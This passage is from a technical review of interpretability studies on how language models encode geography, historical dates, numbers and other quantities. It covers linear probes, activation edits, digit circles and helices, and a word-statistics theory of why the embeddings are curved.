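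The value of $w$ is 0.004 for years of death, about 0.04 for latitude and about 0.03 for longitude. The table gives the correlation the formula predicts, followed by the one Barenholtz measured.

| Expected / measured | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude within countries | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.35 |
| Longitude within countries | 0.18 / 0.05 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.42 / 0.23 |
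| Year within centuries | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

For dates, the measured correlations are almost exactly what a smooth but imprecise timeline would produce, so the weak ordering within centuries is no evidence that the models store centuries. Leaving out a century also makes the results only slightly worse. Given both findings, a list of centuries seems a less natural description than a timeline.

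For places, however, all the measured correlations are below the expected ones, so the probes respond less to a difference in position within a country than to the same difference between countries. Country membership would explain this, but so would a blurred map on which nearby places are hard to tell apart, whatever country they are in. Comparing pairs of towns the same distance apart, some on the same side of a border and some on opposite sides, could distinguish these explanations.

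### What remains when the country is gone

The probe behind those figures was fitted to the whole world, so positions within countries had little effect on its fit. To remove the effect of country, Barenholtz also used a regression to predict each activation from the country alone, subtracted the prediction, and fitted a new probe to the remainder.

Only 3 or 4% of the variance in position lies within countries, so even a perfect probe could not have scored an R² above about 0.04. The new probe scored at most 0.01. The correlation within countries is more informative, and for Llama-2-7B it rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. If the model had encoded only the country, the probe would have found no such correlation. Removing what static embeddings could predict beyond the country lowered the figures to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing the same amount of variance at random barely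 changed them. Word associations like those in GloVe thus account for some of the ordering within countries, but not most of it.

This is the best evidence in the study that Llama-2-7B represents more than countries, but it doesn't yet establish that the model has a map. The probe has thousands of weights and could be adding up information about states and provinces, as the original probe might have done with countries. Large countries also count for more in the pooled correlation because their places are further apart, so a model that sorted American towns by state could score quite well. To rule this out, a researcher could hold out whole provinces after removing the countries.

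### Leaving out a continent

Barenholtz also repeated the block test with larger blocks, leaving out each of five continents in turn. Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and every other representation also scored below zero. The median error in longitude was 152° for the Americas, compared with 8° for all places in a random split.

The negative scores are weaker evidence against a map than they look. R² compares the predictions with the average of all five continents, so always guessing the average of the other four would also score below zero. A true map can also fail this test if it is curved. If a model stored longitude perfectly on a circle, a linear probe fitted only to places spread evenly from 20° west to 150° east would have an R² of 0.99 on those places, yet it would put a town at 90° west at about 35° east. The failure on continents rules out a flat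 map that a probe can extend to unseen parts of the world, but the model could still have a curved one.

Dates again held up better. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and left out each in turn. The probe on Llama-2-7B had a pooled R² of 0.19, and most of the error came from the earliest and latest periods, where it had to extrapolate. For the three middle periods, the median errors were 133, 108 and 97 years, close to the 101 years of a random split. But each of those periods lasted a little over two centuries, so placing everyone at one end of the missing period would give a median error of about 110 years. The probe roughly locates the missing period, but it may do little more.

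### Evidence beyond decoding

Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding cannot establish whether language models have world models, because word associations produce it too, but does not claim that the models lack them. The study does not examine interventions, and it tests no model larger than Llama-2-7B, although the strongest claims about world models concern larger ones.

Interventions have not settled the question either. Chen and colleagues used a probe to edit a model's activations for a city's name. The model got better at naming the country when the edit moved the probe's estimate closer to the city's true coordinates, and worse when the edit moved it further away. But activations that encoded only the country would give the same result. In the invented example, editing a town in Cassia so that the probe reads a higher latitude strengthens the Cassia direction and weakens the Arden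 one, which makes "Cassia" a more likely answer. A better test would measure something the country doesn't determine, such as which of two towns in the same country is further north.

Transformers, the networks behind these language models, can form a map when their training requires one. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on 5,075 real cities that appeared only as codes such as "c_0865". The text contained no country names or coordinates, only the answers to geometric problems, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross. After the networks were trained on seven such tasks, the leading principal components of their activations showed a map of the world. Park had not fitted a probe to coordinates, so the arrangement of the continents must have come from the network. By contrast, Gurnee and Tegmark's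 probes needed many more components to turn Llama-2's activations into latitude and longitude.

The kind of training also changed the shape of the representation. A network trained only on distances arranged the cities in threads, and one trained only on angles arranged them on a sheet, although a linear probe could read coordinates from both. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to the seven-task network. Learning about them through angles helped it with the other tasks, but learning through distances did not. Even a network with a visible map doesn't always add a new place to it in a way that it can use for all its tasks.

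Ordinary text contains no such geometry exercises, but it does contain regular patterns in how often words occur together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the geometry of places and dates to those patterns. If this account is right, word statistics could produce a smooth arrangement of places or years, so finding one would not show that a model had learned anything beyond those statistics.

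## Numbers and other magnitudes

Most evidence on places and dates comes from probes. For other quantities, such as populations, temperatures and written numbers, researchers have relied more on interventions. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked models for facts like birth years, shifted the models' activations, and recorded how the answers changed.

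### Shifting a stated number

They took six properties from the database Wikidata: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property they chose 1,000 well-known people or places and asked questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They saved the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. Their regression predicted the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

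One study used partial least squares, which finds a few directions along which the activations vary most closely with the property being predicted, and predicts from those directions alone. In Llama-2-13B, seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space predicted birth year with an R² of 0.91. Across four models, two to six directions were enough to reach 95% of the best R² for each property. Regression on principal components, which are chosen without regard to the property, needs many more directions.

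For the intervention, Heinzerling and Inui added a multiple of one direction to the activations at and around the name, in five neighbouring layers. They tried 80 strengths on each of 100 new people or places, then computed the rank correlation between the strength and the number in the answer. The table shows some of the answers from Llama-2-13B.

| Edit strength | Popper's birth year, direction 1 | Popper's birth year, direction 5 | Population of Zittau |
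|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 (no edit) | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

These directions are monotonic, meaning that a stronger edit tends to give a larger number. They are not calibrated scales, on which equal edits would change the answer by equal amounts and a researcher could pick the edit that produces 1950. Along direction 5, the strongest positive edit adds 110 years and the strongest negative one removes 22. Zittau, a German town, has a nearly perfect rank correlation even though the edits give it the population of China and then of the whole world. Modell's test on release years was stricter because it used a two-year margin.

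A direction that encoded only "large number" could also pass a monotonic test. To check for this, Heinzerling and Inui edited along one property's direction and asked the model about another property. In Llama-2-7B, the average rank correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others, so the edits were barely specific. In Llama-2-13B, the figures were 0.85 and 0.58. Some of the effect on other properties reflects real correlations, since people born later usually die later.

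The fit of the regression predicted the effect of the edits poorly. In Llama-2-13B, elevation had the lowest R² of the six properties (0.43), but its edits had a rank correlation of 0.88. Longitude had an R² of 0.79, but its edits had a rank correlation of only 0.55.

Heinzerling and Inui left open whether models also use such directions to compare things, for example to decide which of two people was born earlier. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2025) found that intervening in subspaces of this kind changed three models' answers to comparison questions.

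### A single direction for value

Written numbers are a harder test than birth years or populations, because adding 347 correctly requires its exact value. The simplest proposal is that the model stores a number's value along one direction. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tested this on addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They fitted ridge probes to the base-2 logarithm of each number (8.44 for 347), because the raw values cover too wide a range for a stable regression.

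R² was high at every layer, but the probes came within 1% of the true number less than half the time. R² can be high despite such errors because the numbers span a wide range. If each length from 2 to 10 digits is equally common, a probe that used only the number of digits would have an R² of about 0.99. Even with an R² of 0.999, the typical error would be a factor of about 1.2, which could turn 347 into 290 or 420. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions depended mostly on the number of digits.

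Zhu and colleagues then added the value direction to the activations of Mistral-7B while it answered addition problems with four-digit numbers. When they edited layers 14 to 19, the answer increased in 73% of cases. For 2936 + 3519, it rose from 6455 to 12515. Any larger number counted as a success, so this again shows only a monotonic effect.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues is evidence that Mistral-7B does not use a single value for a whole number. The model reads a number one digit at a time, and a probe at the last digit can recover the whole number. They gave the model 5678 + 1234, but replaced the activation at the 8 with the activation from the last digit of 9999. The model answered 6913, which is 5679 + 1234, so the replacement changed only the last digit of 5678. If the model had used the whole value stored at that digit, it would have added 9999 to 1234.

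### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva concluded that models store each digit separately, partly because of the mistakes the models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. The model also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, and its error rate was 6% when they differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If it stored each number as a single noisy value, 347 and 341 should be much harder to tell apart than 347 and 947.

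Their probes map each digit $t$ to a point on a circle:

$$t \mapsto \big(\cos(2\pi t/10),\ \sin(2\pi t/10)\big)$$

The digits of 347 lie at 108°, 144° and 252° on their circles. The same method can be applied to any base by replacing the 10 with that base. In base 7, for instance, 347 is written 1004, so the probes have to recover those digits. On numbers left out of the fit, the base-10 probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. Probes for most other bases did so at most 20% of the time. A probe that placed all the numbers up to 2,000 on one circle was right less than 1% of the time.

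To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "347+0=" and turned one digit's point halfway round its circle, which should change that digit by 5. Turning the tens digit of 347, for example, should produce 397. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable edit along a value direction succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but so many edits fail that the model must also represent the number in some other form, or have copied it elsewhere before the edit.

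### A line and several circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a code that combines value with repetition. They model the activation for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\big]^\top$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ gives each of the nine entries its own direction. A line and a single circle would make an ordinary helix, so they call this a generalized helix. It stores a number's size along the line and its remainders on the circles. For 347, the remainders are 1, 2, 7 and 47.

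They fitted this form to the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, then tested it by patching, which means replacing an activation in one run of the model with a value from elsewhere. They gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the value the fitted helix gives for the right number, and measured how much this raised the model's raw score for the right answer. The table gives the largest effect at any layer of GPT-J for addition and for integer division by 5.

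| What replaced the activation | Addition | Division by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 | 5.48 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.25 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 5.24 |
| Polynomial in $a$ | 3.09 | 4.55 |

For addition, the circles account for most of the effect, and a smooth function of the value does much worse. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect, so the helix is not flexible enough to fit any ordering. But it did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so it evidently leaves out something the model uses for those tasks.

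A model may need circles to add because a line doesn't locate numbers precisely enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, then tried to add numbers by adding their positions along it. For answers below 100, this worked less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. An R² of 0.997 over this range leaves a typical error of about 1.6, enough to turn 47 into 46 or 49.

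The next table compares the codes for 347. The last row is an extrapolation, because the helix was fitted to numbers below 100 and GPT-J's activations change abruptly at 100.

| Code | What it stores for 347 | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 347, or its logarithm 8.44 | Nearby numbers, such as 346 or 349 |
| Digits | 3, 4 and 7 | One wrong digit, such as 357 or 247 |
| Helix | Size, and remainders for 2, 5, 10 and 100 | A multiple of 10 or 100 too high or low, such as 337 or 447 |

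GPT-J's mistakes fit the last two rows. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common in sums that needed a carry, which is evidence against the failure to carry that Kantamneni and Tegmark had suspected. They traced the errors to the last step, in which the model turns the stored sum into a token.

### Adding months in base 10

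*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. Language models represent the months as a circle, so the model could instead have moved six steps around it.

Researchers first trained a search procedure to find small subspaces that carry the month, the number of steps and the answer. Swapping the contents of such a subspace between two prompts should change the answer predictably. In these experiments, the model combined the month and the number of steps at layer 18. The circle of months was present at the token for the starting month, but at the final token, where the model computes the answer, it did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25.

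Feucht and colleagues then swapped activations between tasks. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. Even for month questions the model had got wrong, this swap produced the correct sum in 63% of cases (for example, 30 for twenty months after October), so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

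The model represented the sums on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, even for months, which repeat every 12. Probes fitted only to ordinary addition could steer its answers about months, weekdays and hours. Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18 did most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero only reduced it to 86%.

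As a side effect, the swaps into addition problems that made 14 more likely also made 114 more likely, and sometimes 114 came out ahead. This happened because the two numbers have the same position on all six circles. Only a longer period or a line can separate them. The short periods help to separate neighbouring numbers. For example, 14 and 15 are 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100 but on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that track odd and even sums, probability moved to neighbouring wrong answers.

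A model that represents its inputs well may still add them incorrectly. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) probed a Llama-3.2-1B model fine-tuned on arithmetic. The probes recovered the last digit of each input at the point where the model gives its answer, but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum.

### Precision and compressed spacing

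Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that the precision of a model's input vectors for numbers explains a large share of its errors in elementary arithmetic. Adjusting the vectors to fit the pattern their probe had found reduced the errors. According to *Language models learn universal representations of numbers*, different families of models develop equivalent wave-like codes for numbers, and researchers can largely swap one family's code for another's.

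In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) found that embeddings from major providers represent numbers less precisely when the numbers include decimals or mix positive and negative values. Linear models reconstructed the numbers from the embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95, but principal components explained less than 40% of the embeddings' variance.

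People seem to place numbers on a compressed scale, on which 10 and 20 are further apart than 110 and 120. Zhu and colleagues' probes can't show whether models do the same, because the probes were fitted to logarithms. The probes in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) have the same limitation.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, used the first principal component, which is computed without the numbers' values, so they did not have to choose a scale. They grouped numbers around successive powers of ten and measured the gaps between the groups' average positions. They fitted a growth factor β, the ratio of each gap to the one before. Linear spacing gives a β of 10, because each gap between powers of ten is ten times the last. Logarithmic spacing gives 1, and a value below 1 means stronger compression than logarithmic. For comparison,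 they repeated the measurement with partial least squares fitted to the numbers' values.

| Model | β, first principal component | β, fitted to the values |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The values in the first column indicate spacing that is close to logarithmic or more compressed. The values in the second column are higher for every model, because a regression can combine directions until the spacing matches its target. A linear probe that predicts a number's value well is therefore not evidence that the model spaces numbers evenly.

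The compression may partly reflect the length of the numbers. Each power of ten adds a digit, so a model that tracked only length would appear to use a logarithmic scale. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random strings of letters with matching lengths. In Pythia-2.8B, the strings had a rank correlation of 0.89 and a β of 0.53, close to the 0.94 and 0.54 for numbers. The main difference was that the first component explained 31% of the variance for numbers and 16% for letters.

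Cacioli separated the two influences by comparing the distances between activations for different magnitudes. The logarithm of the magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variance in those distances, and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. This is better evidence of true compression, but it doesn't rule out circles. Cacioli planned to look for repeating patterns only if smooth curves fitted badly, and they never did.

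### Age and temperature

Bhalla and colleagues looked for curves in the activations of layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentence templates in which little changes except one quantity, such as a person's age or a temperature, and plotted the leading principal components of the activations. Age and temperature each formed a smooth curve, with similar values close together.

They then averaged the activations for particular values and moved the model's activation gradually from one average to another. When the model described a temperature in words, its next-token probabilities changed smoothly as the activation moved. Colours and days of the week gave similar results. Bhalla and colleagues don't describe such a test for age, so the evidence for age is only geometric.

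Smooth steering is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If a researcher gradually changes the activation for a cold day into the one for a hot day, the model should describe a hot day at the end whatever path the activation takes. Only the middle of the path is informative, because a model that uses the curve should describe mild weather there.

### Whether the codes exclude one another

The digit and helix codes are hard to tell apart with a probe. Suppose a model stores numbers only on a perfect circle of period 100, so 47 lies 47 hundredths of the way round. A linear probe for the tens digit can rotate the circle back by 4.5 hundredths of a turn, which moves 47 to 42.5 hundredths. The nearest tenth of a turn is 40 hundredths, so the probe outputs 4. This works for every number from 0 to 99, although the model has no separate tens digit. Levy and Geva's edit doesn't distinguish the codes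 either, because half a turn on this circle changes 47 to 97, just as adding 5 to the tens digit does.

A circle for the tens digit stays still from 40 to 49 and then jumps by 36° at 50, while a circle of period 100 moves by 3.6° at every step. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix of period 100 without the numbers ending in 3, then found that those numbers fell roughly in their proper places on it, with 93 between 89 and 95. This favours the circle that moves gradually, at least for two-digit numbers in GPT-J.

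A compressed value direction can coexist with either code. It would separate numbers of very different sizes, such as 347 and 3,470, while the circles would separate close numbers, such as 347 and 348. Levy and Geva also allow that a model may represent the same number in several redundant ways.

Interventions can show which of these representations a model relies on for a particular task. Probes alone would have suggested that Mistral-7B adds whole values and that Llama-3.1-8B counts around a circle of months, but patching contradicted both. However, an edit may fail only because the model has another copy of the number, or may work only when it is unnaturally large. To steer answers about months, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their normal size. Results can also differ between tasks in the same model. For addition in GPT-J, the helix had more than twice the effect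 of a polynomial in the number's value, but for division by 5 the two did equally well.

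## Why a curved code can be read by a linear probe

In the artificial example, a linear probe read age from a half circle with an R² of 0.986, although the code had no straight axis for age. Karkada and colleagues have a theory, based on counts of which words occur near one another, of why real embeddings should contain such curves and how accurately a linear probe can read them. They proved their results for static word embeddings, then looked for the predicted shapes in larger models.

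### From word counts to vectors

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together in a short stretch of text, and $P_i$ the probability of finding word $i$. For two unrelated words, $P_{ij}$ equals $P_iP_j$. Karkada and colleagues measure how far a pair departs from this with the score

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

Unrelated words score 0, and a pair that occurs together twice as often as chance predicts scores 0.67. The score is close to the logarithm of $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$, which is 0.69 for that pair, but it stays between −2 and 2.

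In 2025 Karkada and other co-authors had shown that Word2Vec training approximately chooses vectors so that the dot product of any two words' vectors is as close as possible to the pair's score in the table $M$. The dot product is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. The best vectors come from the eigenvectors of $M$, which are lists of numbers. Multiplying an eigenvector by $M$ only scales it by a constant, called its eigenvalue. If the word vectors have enough entries, each principal component of the months' embeddings is an eigenvector of the months' part of the table, times the square root of its eigenvalue.

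### Why the eigenvectors are waves

The main assumption is that the score of two dates or places depends only on the distance between them. January and February, for example, should occur together about as often as November and December. If any two months $d$ months apart have the same score $C(d)$, each row of the months' table is the row above it shifted by one place.

Now multiply this table by a wave with $n$ cycles a year, whose value in month $m$ is $\cos(2\pi nm/12)$:

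$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi n(m+d)}{12} = \Big[\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi nd}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi nm}{12}$$

The sum runs over all twelve shifts. The sine terms cancel because $C$ is the same for $d$ months ahead and $d$ months back. The bracket is the same for every month, so the result is the original wave times a constant, which means the wave is an eigenvector. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and the two together trace a circle. This works for any $C$ that depends only on distance, and the form of $C$ determines the size of each circle.

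In Wikipedia's text, the scores fall roughly exponentially with distance, so Karkada and colleagues use the kernel $C(\Delta x) = e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, where a larger $\sigma$ means a slower fall. They rescale every range to run from −1 to 1. For a range that repeats, they add up the kernel over further laps, because a text that mentions April and January may mean the January before or the one after. The embedding of a point $x$ on such a loop is then, up to an overall scale,

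$$w(x) = \big[a_1\cos k_1x,\ a_1\sin k_1x,\ a_2\cos k_2x,\ a_2\sin k_2x,\ \dots\big]$$

$$k_n = \pi n, \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

The slowest waves are the largest. With $\sigma = 1$, the second and third circles have 0.52 and 0.35 times the radius of the first. A plot of the first two principal components therefore shows a plain circle. The third component rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

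A range with two ends, such as a timeline, needs a different calculation, because no row of the table wraps round. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too:

$$w(x) = \big[a_1s_1(x),\ a_2c_2(x),\ a_3s_3(x),\ a_4c_4(x),\ \dots\big]$$

Here $s_n$ is a sine wave, $\sin k_nx$, and $c_n$ is a cosine wave, $\cos k_nx$, minus its average. Both are scaled to a standard size. The formula for $a_n$ is the same, but the wavenumbers $k_n$ are no longer multiples of $\pi$. They solve $\tan k = -\sigma k$ for the sines and $\tan k = k/(1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2)$ for the cosines. With $\sigma = 1$, the first three wavenumbers are 2.03, 3.29 and 4.91. The first wave completes about two thirds of a cycle over the whole range and the second about one cycle, so together they form an arch. The faster waves add ripples, like those in the curve for character counts.

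The first wave doesn't quite put the range in order, because with $\sigma = 1$ it peaks at $x = 0.77$ and then falls. On a timeline from 1700 to 2020, the peak would come in about 1984, so sorting years by the leading principal component alone would put the last few decades in reverse order.

### Reading a straight scale from sine waves

None of these components is the coordinate $x$ itself. But a probe can add them up, and any coordinate from −1 to 1 is a sum of sine waves:

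$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\Big(\sin\pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\Big)$$

If all values are equally common, $x$ has a variance of 1/3 and the $n$th term has a variance of $2/(\pi^2n^2)$. The $n$th wave therefore accounts for $6/(\pi^2n^2)$ of the variance of $x$, which is 61% for the first wave, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The cosines contribute nothing. The second column of the table adds up these shares, and the third does the same for the waves of an open range with $\sigma = 1$.

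| Sine waves used | R² on a loop | R² on an open range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.9999 |

A linear probe fits the loop less well because the loop's coordinate jumps between 31 December and 1 January, which are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. Approximating that jump takes many smooth waves. An open range has no such jump, and the R² of its first wave depends on $\sigma$. It is near 0.61 if similarity falls very quickly with distance and near 0.986 if it falls very slowly. In the slow case the first wave is exactly half a cycle, so its R² matches the one for the half circle of ages.

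A probe can use the fast waves without enormous weights, even though these waves are small in the embeddings. The $n$th term of the series shrinks as $1/n$ and the amplitude of the $n$th wave shrinks at nearly the same rate, so with $\sigma = 1$ the weights on the first three sine waves differ by less than 5% in size. Each further wave adds about as much to the ridge penalty as the first but improves the prediction less. Noise of a given size also distorts a small wave more than a large one.

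Karkada and colleagues turn the calculation into a bound. Suppose a researcher keeps the $r$ leading principal components, and slower waves always have larger eigenvalues. For finely spaced points, the best probe's error $\varepsilon^2$, which equals 1 − R², satisfies

$$\varepsilon^2 \le \frac{12}{\pi^2(r-1)} \ \ \text{in one dimension}, \qquad \varepsilon^2 \le \frac{6}{\pi^2}\Big(\sqrt{\frac{r}{\pi}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\Big)^{-1} \ \ \text{in two}$$

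Twenty-one components are enough to guarantee an error of about 6% when reading a date, but reading a position on a map takes about 360. The map needs more because most of its waves run at an angle to both axes, and the proof shows that only waves parallel to an axis help to read its coordinate. The bound may partly explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes needed so many principal components to reach a high R². It applies strictly only to ranges that wrap around, and the table suggests that probes can do much better on open ranges.

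### Months, years and states

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart in a cleaned copy of English Wikipedia containing 2.72 billion words. They kept the 25,000 most common words and computed embeddings directly from the table of scores. They also took activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, for prompts such as "The month of the year is January".

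The months' scores depended on the interval between months much as the assumption requires, and the exponential kernel fitted them well, except for the score of each month with itself. This exception doesn't affect the shape, because adding the same number to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The months formed a circle in both the word embeddings and Gemma. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates traced the predicted curves in other pairs of components as well.

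Historical years formed an open arch with ripples in both models. In the word embeddings, the curve had kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their scores depend on more than the distance between dates. For the years 1900 to 2020, Karkada and colleagues fitted linear probes to growing numbers of components, choosing 60 years at random for training each time. The training error fell at about the rate the bound predicts. Without a ridge penalty, the error on the other years rose sharply once there were as many components as training years.

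The formulas don't apply to the 48 contiguous US states, because the states don't lie on a regular grid. Karkada and colleagues constructed a table in which the score of two states falls exponentially with the distance between their centres, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the map. Similar patterns appeared in the word embeddings, in Gemma and in EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that produces text embeddings. This is weaker evidence than the results for months and years, because they chose the exponential's two parameters by eye and had to leave out Gemma's first component, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

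In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the analysis of months on a Wikipedia sample of only 17 million words. The average score for each interval predicted the scores of individual pairs with an R² of 0.87. The first four components matched the theory with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 per month, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months' names. On the main circle, the typical step from one month to the next was 31°; even spacing would give 30°.

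The theory also extends to other symmetries. If the similarity of two points on a sphere depends only on the angle between them, the eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine waves. Storan and colleagues tested this on 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, using activations in which other researchers had found a map of the sky. The angle explained 49% of the variance in similarity. The first four components consisted mainly of the slowest-varying harmonics and the next four of the second slowest, and the same order appeared in five of the seven models they examined.

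The slowest-varying harmonics on a sphere are its three Cartesian coordinates. A linear probe could therefore read an object's position from three directions, and would have to handle a jump in the target only if the researcher asked for an angle such as longitude. Something similar may apply to places on Earth, where researchers choose latitude and longitude as the targets.

### Deleting the months' shared contexts

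The months' circle comes from more than how often the months occur with one another. Karkada and colleagues set the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 entries still arranged the months in a circle in the right order, and the dot products between months even came close to the deleted scores.

Their explanation is that many other words also have a season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose word $i$ has a favourite time of year $t_i$, and its frequency at time $t$ is

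$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where $g$ is a bump centred on zero that averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

where $K(\Delta)$ is the average of $g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)$ over the year. The score of two words then depends only on the time between their seasons, so the symmetry that the first version of the theory assumed now follows from a shared hidden variable.

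This also explains why the circle survives the deletion. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion sets only 144 of the table's 625 million entries to zero. Embeddings with as many dimensions as words could reproduce those zeros exactly, but these have only 1,000 dimensions, so they capture the broad seasonal pattern and not the deleted entries.

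A smaller experiment by Karkada and colleagues supports this account. They built embeddings from only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again leaving out the scores between months, and the months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months appeared in no clear order.

These results are relevant to the dispute over maps because they show that a model could learn the order of the months from text that never mentions two of them together. Similarly, if many words each contain a little geographic information, that would explain why Barenholtz found that most of the latitude signal remained after removing the directions for country names. Karkada and colleagues suggest that their argument extends to places, but they ran the deletion experiment only on months.

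### Distance along the curve

The theory predicts the shape of a curve from word counts. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start instead from the activations and ask what distances along the curve mean. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as calendar years and the number of years separating them. By this definition, a timeline is one feature no matter how many directions it occupies.

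They assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the representations is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between the values. For vectors of length 1, the squared gap between two points is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For close values, $g(d^2)$ is about $1 + g'(0)d^2$, so the gap is about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$. Adding up many small steps shows that the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the distance it covers in the quantity. The length of a straight line between two distant points may not be proportional, because the line cuts across the bends.

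Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, using a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part of the activations that concerns years. They linked each year to its nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links. The order was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the spacing was uneven, with recent years further apart. The distances fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when they replaced each year by the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the stretch from 1990 to 1999 is 4.7 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1909. They tried the logarithm only after the plain scale had failed, so it needs testing on a model with a different release date.

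This spacing doesn't fit a theory in which only the number of years between two dates matters. The symmetry might still hold on the logarithmic scale, or it might hold in Wikipedia embeddings but not in the layer of GPT-2 that Modell and colleagues studied. As with the spacing of numbers, the difference would hardly affect a linear probe.

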